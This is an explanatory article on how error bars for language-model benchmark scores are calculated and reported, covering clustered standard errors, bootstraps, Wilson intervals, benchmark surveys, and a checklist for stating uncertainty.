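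Developers may also inflate a score by choosing the set-up that gives the highest result. The best of 27 equally good versions will score about two standard deviations above their average through noise alone. Messing uses 27 because Meta tested that many private versions of Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena before its launch. If one AI judge with one prompt replaced the human voters, choosing the best of 27 versions would be expected to add 41 rating points to a typical new model's score. Averaging over three judges and five prompts would reduce the gain to 7 points.

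The objection holds for claims limited to a particular protocol, but not for most claims about capability, where the reply is correct. Treating prompt wordings as random draws is a reasonable approximation when evaluators regard the wordings as interchangeable. It works less well for scaffolds, because there are few of them and users know which one they have. A separate score for each scaffold is more useful to these users than a standard deviation across scaffolds.

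## Do published error bars leave out variation in the success rate?

Many published error bars include the variation in success rate between questions, but very few include variation shared by a whole run, such as the effect of the prompt template. Some include neither and show only the randomness in the model's answers. These bars all look the same on a chart, so "± 1.5" might describe how much a score would change with new questions, or only how much it would change if the model tried the same questions again.

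### Five kinds of error bar

Suppose a model answers 500 questions five times each, under one prompt template. The questions are the earlier mix of 250 hard and 250 easy ones, with an average success rate of 60%, a within-rate variance of 0.15 for a single answer and a between-question variance of 0.09. The standard error of the average over all five runs is 0.8 points if repeating the whole evaluation means reusing the same questions, and 1.5 points if it means drawing new ones. If each repetition of the evaluation also uses a new template, and templates shift the average success rate with a standard deviation of 2 points, the standard error is 2.5 points.

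The table shows the typical result of each method. In the formulas, n is the number of questions, K is the number of answers per question, s is the score, and q is the share of right answers on one question.

| Error bar | Formula | Result (points) | Variation it includes | What it suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binomial, from a single run | √(s(1−s)/n) | 2.2 | Luck and the choice of questions | One run's score, for new questions |
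| Standard deviation of the run scores | Spread of the five scores | 1.7 | Luck | One run's score, for the same questions |
| Standard error from the run scores | The same, divided by √5 | 0.8 | Luck | The average score, for the same questions |
| Pooled binomial | √(s(1−s)/(nK)) | 1.0 | Luck, and too little of the choice of questions | Neither target |
| Clustered by question | √(Var(q)/n) | 1.5 | Luck and the choice of questions | The average score, for new questions |
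| Bootstrap | None; the evaluator resamples the data | 0.7 to 1.7 | Whatever the evaluator resamples | Depends on the resampling |

A more general version of the binomial bar is named after the central limit theorem, the rule that averages of many independent results are roughly normally distributed. It replaces s(1−s) with the observed variance of the question scores, so it also works for partial credit. The two bars are almost identical when answers are scored only as right or wrong.

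Meta's 2024 report on its Llama 3 models was an early example of a developer publishing binomial intervals. Miller argues that these intervals were too wide for partial-credit scores and probably too narrow for reading tests, because several questions in those tests share a passage. The 95% intervals for the report's programming results extended about 7 points to either side. By that measure, two models would have to differ by about 10 points (7 × √2) to be distinguishable, and Wang notes that many of the reported differences were smaller.

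Error bars based on reruns measure only the noise between runs, so they leave out variation from the choice of questions. Wang criticises the 2026 paper on Terminal-Bench for this omission. If a model gets the same questions right on every run, this kind of error bar would be zero.

Wang accepts error bars from reruns when the interest is in the particular questions, as in a driving theory test whose questions are public, or when the aim is to solve specific open problems. Readers also need to know whether such a bar shows the standard deviation of single runs or the standard error of their average. With five runs, the standard deviation is more than twice the standard error.

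The pooled error bar is calculated as if each of the 2,500 answers came from a different question. It therefore understates how much the score would vary with new questions and overstates how much it would vary if the same questions were asked again, as in the LeetCode experiment.

Clustering corrects this by allowing for correlation within groups of results. With N results in total, the squared standard error is

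(1/N²) × the sum over groups of (the sum of x − s within the group)²,

where x is an individual result. If each group consists of the K answers to one question, the inner sum is K(q − s) and N is nK. The formula then reduces to Var(q)/n, which contains both terms in the right proportion. If the questions themselves come in groups, such as several about one passage, the evaluator should cluster by passage, which also takes care of repeated answers. The size of the correction varies. Miller found that it raised the standard error only from 0.46 to 0.51 points on RACE-H, a reading test, although it tripled it on DROP.

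A bootstrap simulates repeating the experiment by drawing many new data sets from the original, with replacement, and recalculating the score each time. Which variance the error bar includes depends on what is resampled, so the label "bootstrap" isn't enough to identify it. Resampling questions that have one answer each reproduces the binomial error bar, while resampling whole questions, with all five answers kept together, gives the clustered one. Sellam and colleagues' method for BERT resamples training runs as well as test examples, so its error bars also include the shared variation from retraining.

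Resampling at more levels can overstate the uncertainty. In the example, resampling the questions and then the five answers within each one gives 1.7 points, when the correct figure is 1.5. The observed shares q already contain luck, and the second step adds most of it again. This effect is small on LeetCode because luck accounts for less of the variance, but it probably explains why the resampled intervals there were 2.05 times as wide as the pooled ones, when the design-effect formula gives 1.99.

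### What benchmarks and developers publish

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* surveys ten benchmarks and three studies that used language models to label text. In the April 2026 version, Messing found published error bars for only four of the 13: AlpacaEval, HELM, Chatbot Arena and Arena-Hard. These error bars cover variation from the choice of test items (or votes, for Chatbot Arena), but not from the judge, the temperature or deliberate changes to the prompt.

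The safety benchmark AILuminate is a partial exception. Its technical paper describes how to calculate upper and lower bounds from the rates at which the AI judges wrongly mark responses as safe or unsafe, but the public leaderboard shows only a grade. Messing found no error bar for MMLU, the Open LLM Leaderboard, MT-Bench, SWE-bench or ARC-AGI.

Omitting an error bar matters more when the benchmark is short. ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has private test sets of 100 to 120 tasks. The best models scored about 77% on its second version in the spring of 2026, which implies a binomial 95% interval of roughly 8 points to either side. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so at a score of 90% the interval would extend only half a point to either side. A reader can calculate both intervals from the score and the number of questions, but not the within-rate variance or the effect of the prompt, so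 omitting those does more harm than omitting a binomial error bar.

Messing's survey also shows how much the number of items affects a ranking. An analysis by the MT-Bench team found that only 22.6% of model pairs had non-overlapping confidence intervals on MT-Bench, which has 80 two-turn questions, compared with 87.4% on Arena-Hard, which has 500 harder questions. But Arena-Hard uses a single AI judge with a single prompt, and its intervals come from resampling the questions, so some of the pairs it separates might switch order under another judge.

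Developers' own charts are harder to classify. In *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, Arawjo (2026) examined several of them:

- Google DeepMind gave the accuracy of a mathematics system plus or minus one standard error.
- Scale AI printed a ± figure on its leaderboard and called it only a "range".
- Epoch AI's interactive charts used standard errors but labelled them as such in only two views.
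- METR, which estimates how long a task AI agents can complete, plotted clearly labelled 95% intervals.
- Anthropic described its bars as "computed by bootstrap sampling within problems".

Arawjo objects that Anthropic's label doesn't make clear whether the bar is a standard error or a confidence interval. The choice of what to resample matters just as much. Taken literally, the label describes a bootstrap that keeps the problems fixed and resamples only the answers. Such a bar would leave out the between-question variance completely. It would also slightly understate the noise from answering the same problems again, because the spread among K answers is on average only 1 − 1/K times p(1−p). With five answers per problem, the standard error is 11% too low, or 0.7 points in the example instead of 0.8, and with one answer it is zero.

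Developers also use error bars to dismiss small differences. The summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1's net accuracy on factual questions was slightly below Mythos 5's, but "within error bars". The summary of the Claude Opus 5.5 card describes a slightly lower result on election integrity as "within the margin of error".

Such statements depend on which error bar the developer uses. Suppose two models each answer the 500 questions in the example five times and find the same questions hard. For new questions, each model's 95% interval extends 3.0 points to either side, so a gap of 3 points would lie within it. But the shared difficulty cancels when the models are compared, so the standard error of the gap is only 1.1 points. The gap is then 2.7 standard errors, which would be good evidence of a real difference under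 that prompt.

Leaderboards based on head-to-head comparisons often publish ratings with intervals. The AA-3D leaderboard, for example, tests models on 55 tasks of building interactive 3D scenes. According to EconoTimes' *Claude Fable 5.2 Tops 3D Scene Benchmark With 1,271 Elo* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 led in November 2026 with a rating of 1,271 and a 95% interval from 1,246 to 1,297. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was second with 1,204 and an interval from 1,176 to 1,232. On the usual Elo scale, a model with a 67-point lead wins about 60% of comparisons.

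An interval computed by resampling individual comparisons would apply only to those 55 tasks. An interval for other scenes would have to resample the tasks too, because all comparisons on one task share the same random draw of that task. A single interval per model also can't show how noisy the gap is between every pair of models on a leaderboard. Wang gives the example of two similar models that both differ greatly from a third. The gap between the similar two is much less noisy than the gap between either of them and the third.

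Other leaderboards lead with a single number. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (Max, Default Fallback) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* ranks the model first of 74 with an index score of 65, and its summary gives no range. Bare scores are still common in research too. Arawjo cites a review of 445 papers on benchmarks, of which only 16% used any statistical test.

### One standard error or a 95% interval?

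An error bar that extends one standard error to either side contains the true value only about 68% of the time, even when calculated correctly. Arawjo argues that readers treat it as nearly certain to contain the true value, and conclude that two models differ whenever their bars don't overlap.

Suppose two independent scores have equal standard errors, and their bars of one standard error just touch. The scores are then two standard errors apart. The standard error of the gap is √2 times that of one score, so the gap is 1.4 times its own standard error, and chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 16% of the time. If 95% intervals just touch, the figure is 0.6%. Readers who look for overlap will therefore accept differences too readily when the bars show one standard error and dismiss them too readily when the bars show 95% intervals.

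On most benchmarks the scores are not independent, because the models answer the same questions. By Wang's rule of thumb, the standard error of the gap between two similar models is about the same as that of one score. The gap therefore has a p-value of about 5%, the usual threshold for significance, when the models' one-standard-error bars just touch, and about one in 10,000 when their 95% intervals just touch. Arawjo's advice to plot 95% intervals is sound for reading one model's score, but a comparison still needs an interval for the gap itself, whichever bars the chart shows.

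Arawjo also suggests letting the error bar fade out beyond the 95% interval instead of ending there. In experiments that Correll and Gleicher published in 2014, people drew more accurate conclusions from charts of this kind than from ordinary error bars. Fading shows the shape of the uncertainty better, but the bar still includes only the variance that the evaluator put into it.

### Small benchmarks

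Intervals based on the central limit theorem also fail when a benchmark has few questions or a score is close to 0% or 100%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) measured this in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints*. They drew 100 true success rates uniformly between 0 and 1. For each rate, they simulated 200 sets of results at each of four benchmark sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions) and counted how often each type of interval contained the true rate. They repeated the whole experiment five times.

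Even with 100 questions, the standard 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and coverage was worse on shorter tests. About three quarters of the shortfall comes from scores of exactly 0% or 100%, where the interval has no width and misses the true rate. When true rates are spread evenly, every number of right answers from 0 to 100 is equally likely, so 2 in 101 data sets have one of these scores. If all the other intervals had the intended 95% coverage, total coverage would be 93.1%.

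The average therefore understates the problem for very strong models. If a model's true success rate is 97%, the standard interval from 100 questions contains it only 80% of the time. Nearly all the misses occur when the model makes at most one mistake, because the interval is then too narrow to reach 97%. For a model with a success rate near 60%, the interval works almost as intended.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a Bayesian interval with a flat prior or the Wilson interval, which dates from 1927. The Wilson interval contains every rate p that satisfies

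|s − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1−p)/n).

The Wilson interval uses each candidate rate p to calculate the noise, whereas the standard interval uses the observed score s, so the Wilson interval's width doesn't fall to zero when the score is 100%. For a model that answers all of 20 questions correctly, the Wilson interval runs from 84% to 100%, and the Bayesian interval is nearly the same. For a model with a true rate of 97%, the Wilson interval on 100 questions contains that rate 97% of the time.

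The simulation somewhat favours the Bayesian interval because the true rates came from the same flat distribution that the interval assumes, which guarantees the right coverage on average. Bowyer and colleagues also tried other distributions, and the Bayesian intervals generally still did at least as well as the standard ones.

In a second simulation, where questions came in groups with different success rates, intervals based on clustered standard errors also had too little coverage on small tests. Of the methods compared, only a Bayesian model with a beta-binomial distribution for each group had the right coverage at every sample size. An ordinary bootstrap also did badly. If all 20 answers on a test are right, every resample is all right too, so the interval has zero width.

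These corrections adjust an interval for small samples, but they don't change which variation it includes. A Wilson interval from a run with one prompt template still leaves out the variation between templates.

### Do published error bars show only luck?

Published error bars leave out variation due to the prompt, but they do include differences between items. Messing writes that confidence intervals leave out both and at best reflect repeated sampling at identical settings. But in Messing's own survey, the error bars for all four benchmarks that have them are calculated over items or votes, so they include the between-question variance even if no one estimates it separately.

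The criticism does apply to error bars based on reruns of the same questions, which Wang says Terminal-Bench uses, and to those from a bootstrap within problems. In the example, the standard error from reruns is 0.8 points, about half the 1.5 points needed to generalize to new questions.

The criticism holds much more widely for conditions that every question in a run shares, such as the template, judge and scaffold. If a run uses only one of each, an error bar computed over its questions contains almost none of the variation between templates, judges or scaffolds, and repeating the run under the same conditions doesn't add it. HELM reduces one such source of variation by averaging over three selections of the worked examples in its prompts, but according to Messing, its error bar covers only the variation from the choice of test items.

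Chatbot Arena includes some of these conditions without a special formula. Its users write their own prompts and cast their own votes, so the wording and the human judge change from one comparison to the next. Messing counts this as uncontrolled variation that the site doesn't separate from sampling noise. An interval calculated from the votes still includes this variation, because it contributes to the spread of the votes. The interval leaves out the effect of anything that stays the same for all of a model's votes, such as the temperature its provider has set.

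Research papers have done more than leaderboards to account for variation in the success rate, but *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*, a post for the machine-learning conference ICLR, describes the adoption of methods for doing so as uneven. Leaving out this variation matters when a developer presents the score as a general measure of ability rather than as the result under one protocol.

### What a report needs to state

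Miller recommends printing the number of questions and the standard error with every score, and the number of groups when questions are related. Messing adds the exact prompt, the model version, the temperature and the number of repeats. Wang asks evaluators to specify whether a bar covers the answers, the questions or both, and whether a comparison pairs the results by question. Together with the distinctions above, this gives seven items:

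1. The target, meaning these questions or new ones, and this protocol or a range of acceptable ones.
2. The number of questions, the number of groups of related questions and the number of answers per question.
3. What changed between repeated answers, such as the random seed, prompt, judge or training run, and how many of each the evaluator used.
4. What stayed fixed, including the prompt text, model version, temperature, scaffold and resource limits.
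5. The formula for the error bar or, for a bootstrap, what the evaluator resampled.
6. Whether the bar shows one standard error, a 95% interval or something else.
7. For a claim that one model beats another, the gap and its own standard error, calculated from the paired results.

Publishing every result for every question would let readers calculate most of these error bars themselves. Where that isn't possible, one sentence could report the essentials, as in this one for the example above: "The model scored 60.0% on 500 questions, answering each five times under one prompt, with a standard error of 0.8 points for these questions and 1.5 points for new ones; we did not measure variation between prompts."
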